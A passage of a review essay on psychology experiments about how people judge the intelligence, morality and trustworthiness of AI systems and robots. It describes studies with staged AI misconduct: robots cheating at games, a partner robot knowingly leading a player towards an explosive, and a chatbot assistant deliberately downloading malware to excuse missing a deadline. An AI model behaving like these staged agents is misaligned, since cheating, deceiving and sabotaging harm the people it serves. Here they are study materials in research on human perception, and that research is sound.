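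People who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned it a larger share of the responsibility. Joo measured this by asking whether the AI could plan and make intentional decisions, and whether it had emotions and a personality. Each extra point on the 7-point scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 percentage points less for the company. Perceived emotions and personality were more strongly linked to the AI's share than perceived planning and awareness were.

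These are correlations, so Joo next changed how human the AI seemed. Some participants read about a plain program that had put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines. Others read that the program was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who enjoyed hiking, had a dog and loved Star Wars. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024), a press summary of the research, people blamed an AI more when they saw its mind as more human-like. The company received less blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total, so that more blame for one party meant less for another, and not when they rated each party separately.

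People may therefore blame an AI more if they think it has a mind, and also see it as more capable, since planning and deciding are abilities. Blame does not require a moral violation. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, a paper on how people explain machines' behaviour, cites an experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task. Researchers have to ask about ability directly to find out whether immorality makes an AI seem less able.

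### Low morality and rated intelligence

Myers and Everett did ask directly, though about general intelligence rather than skill at a particular job. In their Study 1a, 695 British adults read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had tested the agent thoroughly and found its morality to be either extremely high or very low. Others read the same kind of report about its intelligence. Participants were told to assume that the experts were right, then rated the agent's intelligence, morality, trustworthiness and dangerousness, each on a single question from 1 to 7.

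In Study 1b, 739 participants read about either Tom or OmegaAI, described as having low morality or low intelligence, and gave their ratings. They then read that a breakthrough, in medicine for Tom or in machine learning for OmegaAI, had drastically raised that one trait, and gave their ratings again.

In both experiments, participants rated the more moral agent as more intelligent:

| Experiment | Agent | Rated intelligence, low morality | Rated intelligence, high morality | Difference |
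|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups (Study 1a) | AI | 4.69 | 5.30 | 0.61 |
| Separate groups (Study 1a) | Human | 3.81 | 5.24 | 1.43 |
| Before and after (Study 1b) | AI | 4.26 | 5.25 | 0.99 |
| Before and after (Study 1b) | Human | 3.61 | 4.16 | 0.55 |

In Study 1a, the moral description accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in intelligence ratings that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial eta squared = .15). The result fits the inept sinner hypothesis, but participants still rated the AI with very low morality as more intelligent than an average person. It scored +0.74 on a scale from −3 to +3, while Tom with very low morality scored −0.33.

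Neither experiment included an agent of ordinary morality, so they cannot separate the penalty for being immoral from the credit for being moral. A pilot study gives a rough idea of a neutral rating. Its participants read about an OmegaAI comparable to ChatGPT, with no information about its morals, and rated its intelligence at about 4.9. That is 0.2 points above the immoral AI in Study 1a and 0.4 below the moral one, which would make the penalty smaller than the credit. The comparison is shaky because the pilot had different participants and a differently worded question. In another pilot, which described OmegaAI as no better than current models and sometimes worse, the starting rating was only 2.9.

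The descriptions of morality also contained some information about ability. Myers and Everett defined morality as "the ability to make morally good decisions", along with caring about others, avoiding harm and knowing the right thing to do. By this definition, an AI with very low morality makes poor decisions and does not know right from wrong. Some participants may have rated it as less intelligent simply because the description implied that it lacked these abilities.

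The two pilots with a moral upgrade suggest how much the wording matters. When the ChatGPT-like system became "super moral", its intelligence rating rose only from 4.90 to 5.02, which could be due to chance. The rating did rise on the scale that compared the system with a human. In the other pilot, the upgrade raised rated intelligence from 2.84 to 4.42. But participants in that pilot first read a reminder that the old system had struggled with basic questions, and then read about a breakthrough in its moral *understanding*. Many readers would conclude that the whole system had improved.

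### Why the two designs disagree about humans and AI

Morality affected the human's rated intelligence more than the AI's in Study 1a, but the reverse was true in Study 1b. Myers and Everett say that the link between morality and intelligence is similar but not identical for the two agents.

The results for the immoral characters were similar in both experiments. The immoral AI scored 4.69 for intelligence in one and 4.26 in the other, while the immoral man scored 3.81 and 3.61, so he seemed clearly less intelligent than the AI in both. The highly moral AI also scored almost the same in both, at 5.30 and 5.25. Only the highly moral man's score differed substantially, at 5.24 when he had always been good and 4.16 when a medical breakthrough had made him so.

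A likely reason is that the two versions of the good man have different histories. A man whom friends and experts call extremely moral has presumably shown good judgment for years, which a reader can take as a sign of intelligence. A man who was bad until last week has no such record, and medicine that makes him kinder gives no reason to think he is also cleverer. A breakthrough in machine learning, however, sounds like it would improve the whole product. If this is right, Study 1b mostly shows that people expect upgrades to improve software in general, which has little to do with how they react to wrongdoing.

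Study 1a comes closer to testing how bad conduct affects a reputation, and it suggests a weaker effect for AI than for humans. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the same wording changed Tom's rated morality by 4.51 points (from 1.99 to 6.50) but OmegaAI's by only 3.10 (from 2.76 to 5.86). People seem to have found it harder to imagine an extremely moral or immoral machine. Each point of rated morality corresponded to 0.32 points of rated intelligence for Tom and 0.20 for OmegaAI. If the relationship is linear, changing OmegaAI's rated morality as much as Tom's would have produced a difference of about 0.9 points in rated intelligence instead of 0.61. The smaller change in morality would then explain about a third of the gap between the two agents in the effect on rated intelligence.

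Neither experiment had participants rate an AI with a clean reputation and then learn something bad about it, which is the order Stellar and Willer's first experiment used with students. In Study 1b, the agent always began as bad and became good.

### From intelligence to morality

People also infer morality from intelligence. In Study 1a, participants rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI at 3.49 for morality and the unintelligent one at 2.55. The corresponding ratings for Tom were 4.85 and 4.25. Participants still thought the highly intelligent OmegaAI was less moral than an average person. In Study 1b, the intelligence upgrade raised the AI's morality rating by 1.11 points and Tom's by only 0.23.

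This inference could be fairly sensible, because an agent needs some intelligence to understand a moral rule or foresee that an action will hurt somebody. Myers and Everett therefore separated two parts of morality in their later studies. They defined moral competence as the ability to understand moral norms, predict the good and bad outcomes of an action and explain why it was right or wrong. They defined moral motivation as concern with avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. A clever fraudster, for example, may have a lot of moral competence but very little moral motivation.

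They also defined intelligence narrowly as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. Philosophers who defend the orthogonality thesis argue that an agent can have almost any level of this ability together with almost any goals. If participants reasoned this way, describing an agent as highly intelligent might raise their ratings of its moral competence but should not change their ratings of its moral motivation.

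Higher intelligence raised ratings of both moral competence and moral motivation. In Study 2a, 353 participants rated the highly intelligent AI 4.01 for moral competence and 4.03 for moral motivation, compared with 2.08 and 2.77 for the unintelligent one. In Study 2b, 362 people rated the agent before and after an intelligence upgrade. The AI's moral competence rose from 2.22 to 4.73 and its moral motivation from 2.76 to 4.51. The moral competence of Tom, the human agent, rose by nearly as much as the AI's, but his moral motivation rose only from 3.94 to 4.78.

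Participants could have given these answers without believing that intelligence makes an agent care more. Study 3 asked 365 people directly how much an intelligence upgrade would change each trait, on a scale from −50 (a drastic reduction) to +50 (a drastic increase). They expected the AI's moral competence to rise by 19 points and its moral motivation by 14. For Tom, they expected increases of 19 and 12, which were not reliably different from the AI's. Study 3 therefore did not reproduce the AI's larger gain in motivation from Study 2b when people stated the expected change themselves.

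Someone who believes that smart machines mean well and then catches an AI lying can resolve the conflict by deciding that the AI is less smart than they thought. Myers and Everett suggest that people may see low morality in an AI as a failure to understand moral principles, whereas they more readily suspect a human of malice. That would link immorality to incompetence, but the researchers did not ask participants why they rated the immoral AI as less intelligent.

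### Can a halo effect explain the link?

Myers and Everett argue that a simple halo effect cannot explain their results, because the ratings did not all change by the same amount. Describing an agent as more moral affected ratings of its intelligence more than describing it as more intelligent affected ratings of its morality. The size of the effects also depended on the agent, and describing an agent as more intelligent raised ratings of its moral competence more than ratings of its moral motivation.

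The first of these arguments is weaker for AI than for humans. In Study 1b, the moral upgrade raised Tom's intelligence rating by 0.55 points, while the intelligence upgrade raised his morality rating by 0.23. The AI ratings did not show this asymmetry, since the moral upgrade raised the AI's intelligence rating by 0.99 points and the intelligence upgrade raised its morality rating by 1.11. One pilot found a strong asymmetry for AI, but its text suggested a general improvement. The other pilot found none on the main ratings.

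Ratings of danger are better evidence against a halo effect. In Study 3, people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous. If intelligence had created a generally good impression, the AI should have seemed safer. But this evidence concerns only what people infer from intelligence. When Myers and Everett varied morality in Studies 1a and 1b, the more moral AI seemed more intelligent, more trustworthy and less dangerous, as a halo effect predicts.

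If people who disliked OmegaAI marked it down on everything, then among those who read the same description, the ones who thought it less moral should also have thought it less intelligent. In Study 1a, the correlation between ratings of morality and intelligence was only .18 for the moral AI and .16 for the immoral AI. Neither was statistically significant, and both were far below the correlations in the ratings by Thorndike's officers. But each group had only about a hundred people, too few to rule out a weak correlation. None of the experiments included ratings of a quality unrelated to both morals and intelligence, so a horn effect remains a possible explanation for the immoral AI's lower rating.

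### Trust and danger

In Study 1a, morality affected trust in Tom, the human, much more than intelligence did, but the two affected trust in OmegaAI about equally. Trust in Tom fell from 6.15 when he was described as extremely high in morality to 2.15 when he was described as very low, while low intelligence reduced it only from 4.81 to 4.14. For OmegaAI, low morality reduced trust from 4.68 to 3.10, and low intelligence reduced it from 4.29 to 2.70. A scandal could therefore reduce trust in an AI system directly, because people think it is bad, and indirectly, if they also come to think it is less intelligent.

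In Study 2b, higher intelligence raised trust in the AI by about two points but barely raised trust in Tom. Myers and Everett write that higher intelligence increased trust in every study, but in one of their pilots, trust in the ChatGPT-like system fell slightly, from 3.82 to 3.64, after it became super-intelligent.

Study 3 found only correlations, but they suggest that people want a smart AI to care about morality as well as understand it. Participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness. Among people who expected the same change in motivation, those who expected more moral competence trusted the agent slightly less. Perhaps they pictured an agent that knew exactly what people find wrong without caring about it.

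Intelligence had no consistent effect on how dangerous the AI seemed. Higher intelligence made it seem more dangerous in three of the four pilots and in Study 3, slightly less dangerous in the fourth pilot and in Study 2b, and no different in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a. Myers and Everett think intelligence has opposing effects because people expect a smarter AI to be capable of more harm but less inclined to do it. Morality had a clearer effect in Studies 1a and 1b, where the more moral AI always seemed less dangerous, though it made no difference in two pilots.

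### What trait descriptions leave out

Participants who read that experts had found very low morality in an AI were given a judgment of its whole character and told to accept it. By contrast, someone who learns that a chatbot has invented a refund policy has to decide how much that one act reveals about the system, and can blame the company or a bug instead. Participants also had no information about how well OmegaAI did any particular task, so these experiments test only the weak form of the halo effect, in which people guess at what they do not know.

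A single question about how intelligent an AI is also has limits as a measure because it is so broad. Somebody might call a system unintelligent and still think it is excellent at reading X-rays. The participants were all British and took part online in 2023, according to the data record, Everett's *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025* (2026). People who have since used much more capable systems may have firmer opinions about what AI can do and rely less on morality as a clue, but the studies offer little support for this, because participants' familiarity with AI made almost no difference to the results.

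It is also unclear whether Study 1a was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published a plan before collecting data so that they could not pick their analyses afterwards. Myers and Everett count all nine studies as preregistered in the article. In their supplement, they link to a plan for Study 1a but also say it was the only study that was not preregistered.

### The experiment still to be done

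Searches of the research literature have found no experiment in which people see a concrete violation by an AI system, with its record on the task held fixed, and then judge how skilled it is. Several studies include some of these elements. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) compares an immoral act by an AI with a morally neutral one, while Myers and Everett have neither a concrete act nor a neutral comparison. Its results concern moral agency (the capacity to do right or wrong) and whether people see the AI as something that others can wrong.

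*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* describes a trust game that people played with human and AI partners. The researchers varied warmth and competence independently, so some partners seemed cold but capable. The high-competence partners averaged 5.76 for competence and the low-competence ones 3.14. Myers and Everett recommend a similar design for morality and intelligence, which they varied only one at a time. Researchers could run most of the missing experiment on how an AI's misconduct affects judgments of its competence by replacing coldness with misconduct and comparing the skill ratings of equally competent partners.

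*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) is the closest match. It describes a planned game in which a person and a robot search for hidden targets. Gold targets add 100 points to the team's score. In one version, the robot sometimes picks red targets, which subtract 100 points from the team's score. In the other, it picks pink targets, which move 100 points from the team's score to the robot's own. The researchers expect people to attribute the red targets to poor performance and the pink ones to a lack of integrity. A follow-up plan, *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022), moves the game from a flat grid to a realistic 3D simulation.

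Both plans test how the two kinds of violation affect trust. The game could also test all three predictions about competence if it included a few questions about the robot's skill at finding targets and a third version in which the robot loses the same points through bad luck. The robot that picks pink targets is no worse for the team than the one that picks red, but players might think it less skilled, as the inept sinner hypothesis predicts. Or they might decide that it is rather good at the game, since it can tell the targets apart and gets the points it is trying to get.

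## Experiments with robots and chatbots that misbehave during a task

Someone who watches a robot cheat sees how well it cheats, which a written description leaves out, and this may count in favour of the robot's abilities. A player who loses a round because of the cheating also has a personal grievance.

Researchers have mostly created these situations with simple games. In 2010, Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot that either played fairly, announced that it had won when it had lost, or changed its hand gesture to win. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that players spoke more words to a robot that cheated. Short and colleagues treated this as a sign that players saw it as an agent, something that acts on purpose. The changed gesture had a stronger effect than the false announcement, perhaps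 because a robot that announces the wrong winner may only have misread the hands. According to *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), players also rated the game as less fair and honest when the robot cheated.

Litoiu and colleagues used the same game in 2015 with a robot that changed its gesture to win, lose or tie. According to Yasuda and colleagues, players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version. Surprise alone can't explain this, since a robot that cheats to lose is at least as surprising. Litoiu and colleagues proposed that people have an evolved "cheating detector" that protects them from exploitation. Another possibility is that people look for somebody to blame when they lose.

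### A cheating robot and a cheating human

Ullman and colleagues asked directly about intelligence and compared a robot with a human. They recruited 200 Americans online and kept 179 after excluding, for example, people who had not understood the rules. Each participant watched two videos of the board game Battleship, in which players call out squares to sink ships they cannot see. A man called David played against Kevin, who was a human for 87 participants and a small humanoid robot for the other 92. In one video, Kevin followed the rules. In the other, Kevin moved a ship out of the line of fire and called David's shot a miss. Participants rated Kevin after each video on scales from 1 to 7:

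| Rating | Human, honest | Human, cheating | Robot, honest | Robot, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating greatly reduced trust in both the human and the robot player, but it changed their rated intelligence far less. Participants rated the human as slightly less intelligent when he cheated, as the inept sinner hypothesis predicts, and the robot as slightly more intelligent, as the evil genius hypothesis predicts.

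The interaction was statistically significant (p = .01), so cheating probably affected the two players differently. Ullman and colleagues did not report a separate test for each player. If ratings varied about equally in both groups, their figures imply that the robot's rise of 0.27 points would just reach statistical significance (p ≈ .04) and the human's drop of 0.20 points would not (p ≈ .12). The robot's rise is also small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

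Kevin won in every video, so the result gave participants no reason to think that the cheating Kevin was the worse player. But they did not rate Kevin's skill at Battleship. The intelligence score averaged ratings of "intelligence" and "cleverness", and people may call a successful trick clever without expecting the trickster to play well. An honest win is arguably better evidence of skill, because the cheating Kevin won only after moving a ship that David was about to hit.

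Ullman and colleagues suspect that participants compared each player with what they expected of a typical human or robot. Few people in 2014 had seen a robot notice a threat to its ship, move the ship and lie about the result, so the cheating may have looked like an impressive technical feat. Participants would already have assumed that a grown man could do the same. If this is right, they gave the robot credit for the abilities that cheating requires rather than for single-minded ruthlessness, the usual reason for expecting an evil genius. The credit should also shrink as people get used to capable machines. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a robot that does something equally elaborate but honest.

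### Cheating, cursing and insults

Players might see agency in a cheating robot because it breaks a norm, and breaking any norm might have the same effect. Yasuda and colleagues give the example of littering. Someone who puts an empty container in a bin may just be following custom, but observers attribute littering to something in the person's mind, such as laziness or indifference to the environment. By this reasoning, a rude robot should seem as much of an agent as a cheating one.

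In one experiment, 80 people from around Yale University each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. The robot behaved oddly the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20. For 20 players it changed its gesture to win, for another 20 it swore, and for another 20 it told them that they "still suck at this game". For the last 20 it said that it needed to stretch its hand, which breaks no norm.

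Players who faced the cheating robot spoke, on average, 35 per cent of all their words in the rounds when it cheated, compared with 15 per cent for the insults, 10 per cent for the swearing and 7 per cent for the stretching in the other groups. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating more often made them angry, confused or surprised. In written answers after the game, only the cheating group was significantly more likely than the stretching group to describe the robot as an agent or credit it with intentions. The researchers found no significant difference when they compared cheating directly with swearing or insults, so this does not establish that cheating has a special effect.

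Players also rated the cheating robot as less fair and less honest than any of the others. It had played honestly for at least the last ten rounds before these ratings, so good behaviour did not fully restore its reputation. Yasuda and colleagues did not ask for ratings halfway through, so they could not tell whether some trust had come back.

The only significant result about ability was that players rated the insulting robot as more "knowledgeable" than the stretching one (p = .049). Yasuda and colleagues suggest that a robot that calls somebody a bad player implies that it knows better. This would support the evil genius hypothesis only weakly, since the result barely reached significance and "knowledgeable" was one of several traits on the questionnaire. The players also answered a question about how well the robot had played, but the researchers did not report how those answers differed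 between versions.

Yasuda and colleagues report no reliable change in how knowledgeable the cheating robot seemed. With 20 people in each group, their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. It would almost certainly have missed an effect the size of the rise in the Battleship robot's rated intelligence, which was about 0.2. Rock-paper-scissors is also a poor test of competence because most people regard it as a game of luck.

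### Does agency imply competence?

People can see a robot as more of an agent, meaning that it acts on purpose, without judging it more competent. For example, someone might think a robot cheated at a game on purpose without thinking it plays the game well.

In the Battleship experiment, cheating raised the human's rated intentionality by 0.79 points but lowered his rated intelligence. It raised the robot's rated intentionality by only 0.38 points, but also raised its rated intelligence. If seeing more intention in a player made people think the player more intelligent, cheating should have raised the human's rated intelligence more than the robot's. Ullman and colleagues warn, however, that the single question about intentionality may have confused participants.

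Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people for *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. Respondents read moral dilemmas and imagined asking a chatbot for advice. Those who thought the chatbot more intelligent also tended to think it more moral, but not significantly more autonomous or intentional. Those who thought it human-like or lifelike did see more agency in it. These results are only correlations based on imagined conversations, but they are a reason not to treat the agency findings from the rock-paper-scissors games as evidence about competence.

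### Moral failures compared with poor performance

In the planned game with red and pink targets, a selfish robot harms the team exactly as much as a clumsy one. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* argues that researchers had studied how to repair trust after various failures, but not how different failures affect trust in the first place. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* also asks whether physiological signals could reveal gains and losses in moral trust and performance trust.

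Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025), in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that integrity failures damaged moral trust more, while competence failures affected performance trust. A master's thesis with the same title describes a laboratory set-up of this kind, in which people played collaborative games with a humanoid Pepper robot that either played badly or cheated. In an online experiment, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), moral violations also harmed moral trust more, and they made people less willing to work with the robot again.

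People therefore distinguish a dishonest robot from an incompetent one. But a moral violation that mainly lowers moral trust can also lower performance trust. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a robot's self-interested behaviour hurt its perceived benevolence and integrity more than its perceived ability. A smaller loss of perceived ability would fit both a mild version of the inept sinner hypothesis and a horn effect that lowers some judgments more than others.

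There is some evidence that opinions of a robot's mind, morals and trustworthiness rise and fall together. In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks cites research from 2021 in which a robot's bad behaviour lowered trust, and its good behaviour raised it, across a range of moral situations. Banks tested whether a claim about one quality affects judgments of others. In the experiment, 422 Americans read that a humanoid robot had or lacked one quality, such as authentic intelligence or trustworthiness, and then watched a video of the robot introducing itself. They then rated whether it had a mind, was capable of morality, could feel pain and was trustworthy.

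Positive claims raised the ratings overall, and negative claims lowered them. Which quality the claim was about made no significant difference, although the result was close to the threshold (p = .058). This resembles a halo effect, but having a mind is not the same as having skill, and a robot capable of morality may still behave badly. In a later in-person experiment with the robot, the four judgments no longer formed a stable group. Strong links between ratings in an online experiment may therefore weaken when people meet a real machine.

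### Harm by mistake and harm by choice

Kox and colleagues kept the harm the same in their experiment and changed only the reason for it. Forty-four students, nearly all of them Dutch, carried out two missions in a computer game resembling a first-person shooter, following a partner who had an explosives sensor. Half of the students had a human soldier as their partner and the other half had a four-legged robot, but an experimenter in the next room controlled both.

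In each mission, the partner first guided the student safely past an explosive. It then led the student towards another, which went off a few metres ahead but did no harm. In one mission, the partner later explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route to save time, knowing that this put the student in danger.

The students rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity (whether it was honest and principled) at three points in each mission. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

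| Reason given | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered ability ratings about twice as much as the other two. The students did not yet know why it had happened, and they seem to have suspected incompetence more than bad intentions. People who see an AI system cause unexplained harm may suspect the same, and would then rate the system as less competent before judging it immoral.

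Benevolence ratings then recovered completely when the partner blamed its sensor and fell further when it admitted taking the risk on purpose. Ability ratings ended at about the same level either way (3.0 and 2.8). At first glance, this looks like moral decoupling, since the students thought much worse of the partner's intentions without thinking much worse of its skill.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because a partner that took a risk on purpose presumably had a working sensor. Its ability rating should therefore have recovered further than that of a partner with a weak sensor, but it didn't. A penalty for its bad intentions may have cancelled out the advantage, or students may have blamed the weak sensor and not the partner, as some of their written answers suggest. One student who had the robot partner wrote that "it bases its decisions on what its sensors detect". If many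 students thought this way, the weak sensor did little harm to the partner's reputation, so having a working one gave no advantage to cancel.

Other ratings from the same experiment count against a strong horn effect. Students liked the partner about 0.7 points less on a 5-point scale when it had endangered them on purpose, but rated its intelligence only about 0.15 points lower, which could easily be chance. Within each version of the mission, students who liked the partner less also tended to think it less intelligent, with correlations of .61 and .68. If dislike had caused the low intelligence ratings, correlations of that size would predict a drop of roughly half a point, much more than the actual drop. However, an experiment with 44 people could miss a true drop of a few tenths of a point.

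Kox and colleagues found no reliable difference between the human partner and the robot, but in an earlier study they cite, people judged robots more harshly than humans for failures of ability and less harshly for failures of integrity or benevolence. Both partners in Kox and colleagues' experiment were animated characters that took no real risks, and each group had only 22 students, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

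The partner put the mission ahead of the student's safety but gained nothing for itself, so it is also debatable whether its choice was a moral violation. Kox and colleagues chose this case because they consider it more realistic than the greedy or deceitful robots in earlier experiments. A robot that lied about the route might have been judged more harshly.

### Apologies, denials and compensation

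After an honest mistake, perceived ability recovered less than the other parts of trust. Ability ratings fell by 1.6 points after the explosion and regained 0.6 after the error explanation, while benevolence and integrity regained nearly all they had lost. Every group of students received an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. Kox and colleagues also point out that the partner's admission, "I failed to advise you correctly", may have worked as an apology.

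According to their review, studies of apologies and denials conflict. Some found that denials work better after failures of integrity and apologies after failures of ability, while another found the opposite. An apology from a robot accused of cheating confirms the charge, but a denial can make matters worse. In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), the 82 participants were more likely to retaliate against a robot when its breach of trust appeared to be a matter of integrity and it denied responsibility. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, whether the robot had failed in competence or in integrity. People who are generally trusting responded better to apologies.

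Compensation may work better than words. It was the most effective strategy in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, where it raised trust and willingness to collaborate and reduced discomfort. A robot can make up for what a player has lost in a game, but compensating somebody for a chatbot's false medical advice would be harder.

A robot can also justify its action by naming the values behind it. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants in total. These justifications reduced disapproval and restored some of the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even among people who disagreed with its decision. They also worked better than explanations of why the robot had acted.

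This seems to conflict with the result from the military game, where the partner justified its choice by saying it saved time, and its perceived benevolence fell even further. However, the students in that game were themselves in danger, and people may accept a justification more readily when someone else was harmed. Saving time is also a weak reason for leading a person towards explosives.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored its trustworthiness. The mistakes were failures of performance, so the experiment does not show whether people would be as forgiving of a robot that cheats.

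### A chatbot's manner and its moral stance

Chatbots can also give moral advice, which may affect how people see them. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Each participant first talked to a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. Some had a warm, supportive chatbot that used emojis, and others had one that was formal, logical and efficient.

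Participants then read a moral dilemma in which either lives were at stake or the possible harm was less serious. The chatbot gave a pre-written answer that either accepted harm to one person to save more people or refused to cause any harm. Participants rated how far the chatbot seemed to act deliberately and feel moral concern, and how trustworthy it seemed in competence, benevolence and integrity.

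The chatbot's style, warm or formal, had little effect by itself. When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral feeling. But when lives were at stake, they saw more moral agency and moral feeling in the formal one, particularly if it accepted harm to save more people. Zhang concludes that a chatbot's style has to fit the seriousness of the situation.

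Dolan reports the effects on overall trustworthiness, so readers cannot tell whether the chatbot's moral stance changed opinions of its competence. The formal chatbot sounded competent, but the experiment did not make it any better at giving advice. Neither chatbot committed a clear moral violation, because decent people defend both answers to such dilemmas.

The results differ from those for Brad, the student in Rom's experiments, who seemed colder but more competent when he accepted harm to save lives. People attributed slightly more moral feeling to the chatbot when it accepted the harm. Zhang suggests that they may have read its answer as concern for saving as many lives as possible. Perhaps people also expect a machine to calculate, so a calculated answer doesn't make it seem colder.

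## Whether one system's wrongdoing lowers opinion of other systems

A bank's loan-screening program, a hospital's X-ray reader and a companion chatbot may have different makers and purposes, but journalists call all three AI. If a scandal about the first lowers people's opinion of the other two, products that did nothing wrong can lose users. Psychologists call it moral spillover when one agent's moral or immoral act changes people's attitudes toward other agents. As an example among humans, *The AI Double Standard* cites research in which people held a criminal's biological relatives morally responsible for the crime.

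Companies already worry that one AI system's wrongdoing will lower opinion of others. In 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, who was then run over by a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. Cruise took all 950 of its driverless cars off American roads, and California officials claimed that the company had not fully disclosed what happened. Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023) treats the episode as a problem for self-driving cars in general. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, lists loss of trust in other AI systems among five reactions that companies should expect after a failure.

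### The assistant that sabotaged its office

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis describe two preregistered experiments with American adults. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, on the day of an important deadline. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted coworkers' work, and many employees were scolded. In the neutral version, the assistant followed standard procedure to download specialised software and worked as usual.

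Participants then rated both the assistant and its group, meaning chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general, on three scales from 1 to 7, none of which measured skill. Negative moral agency was how likely the assistant or group seemed to do wrong, such as by breaking the law. Positive moral agency was how likely it seemed to do good, such as by saving someone at risk to itself. Moral patiency, or moral standing, was how much it seemed to deserve moral concern, such as respectful treatment.

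The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but called the assistant Ezal, a name that a pilot group had found neither very human nor very machine-like. Participants now rated AIs in general and humans in general instead of assistants. The ratings of negative moral agency were:

| Experiment | Who was rated | After neutral act | After immoral act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | +1.90 |
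| First | Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| First | The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | +2.63 |
| First | Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| Second | Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | +2.79 |
| Second | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Second | Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | +2.88 |
| Second | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, participants condemned the human assistant more than the chatbot. (The article's text reports that the chatbot's rating rose more, but its averages show the opposite.) Yet suspicion of chatbots as a group rose 63 per cent as much as suspicion of the chatbot itself, while the equivalent figure for humans was 31 per cent. The researchers did not test these proportions. They directly compared the rise in suspicion of each group, and the difference just missed statistical significance (p = .07),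 so they concluded that spillover was similar for chatbots and humans.

Ratings of positive moral agency, meaning expectations of good conduct, fit the same pattern, although two of the article's averages seem to be swapped. Switching them back makes the figures match the overall averages printed beside them, and the ratings then show a drop of 0.55 points for chatbots in general and 0.65 for human assistants in general. The rating of the individual chatbot fell by 0.87 and that of the individual human assistant by 2.12.

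The second experiment found the double standard that the paper's title refers to. Participants condemned the AI and the human, both named Ezal, about equally, but only the AI's act worsened opinion of its group. The rise of 1.10 points for AIs in general is a large effect, about 0.8 standard deviations, while ratings of humans in general almost didn't change.

"Double standard" refers to the change in the ratings, not their level. Participants who had just read about the sabotaging AI still rated AIs as less likely to do wrong (3.61) than participants who had read about a harmless human rated humans (4.05). People already know that some humans lie and cheat, so reading about one bad human assistant tells them little about humans in general. Participants may have had fewer settled opinions about AI, a possibility that Manoli and colleagues also raise.

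The act also somewhat lowered the moral standing of other AIs. In the second experiment, the average rating for AIs in general fell from 4.28 to 3.65, and the rating for humans in general fell from 6.59 to 6.34. The researchers count the human drop as no effect (p = .47), but the human ratings varied so little that a test using them alone would probably have found the drop statistically significant. A human's misconduct may therefore slightly reduce how much concern people think humans in general deserve.

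Dislike of the assistant probably does not explain the spillover, because the results held when the researchers adjusted for how much participants liked it and for other personal differences. General negativity is also an unlikely explanation. Participants in the second experiment rated both AIs and humans, regardless of which kind of assistant they had read about, and the results held when the analysis accounted for both ratings.

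### Errors by government algorithms

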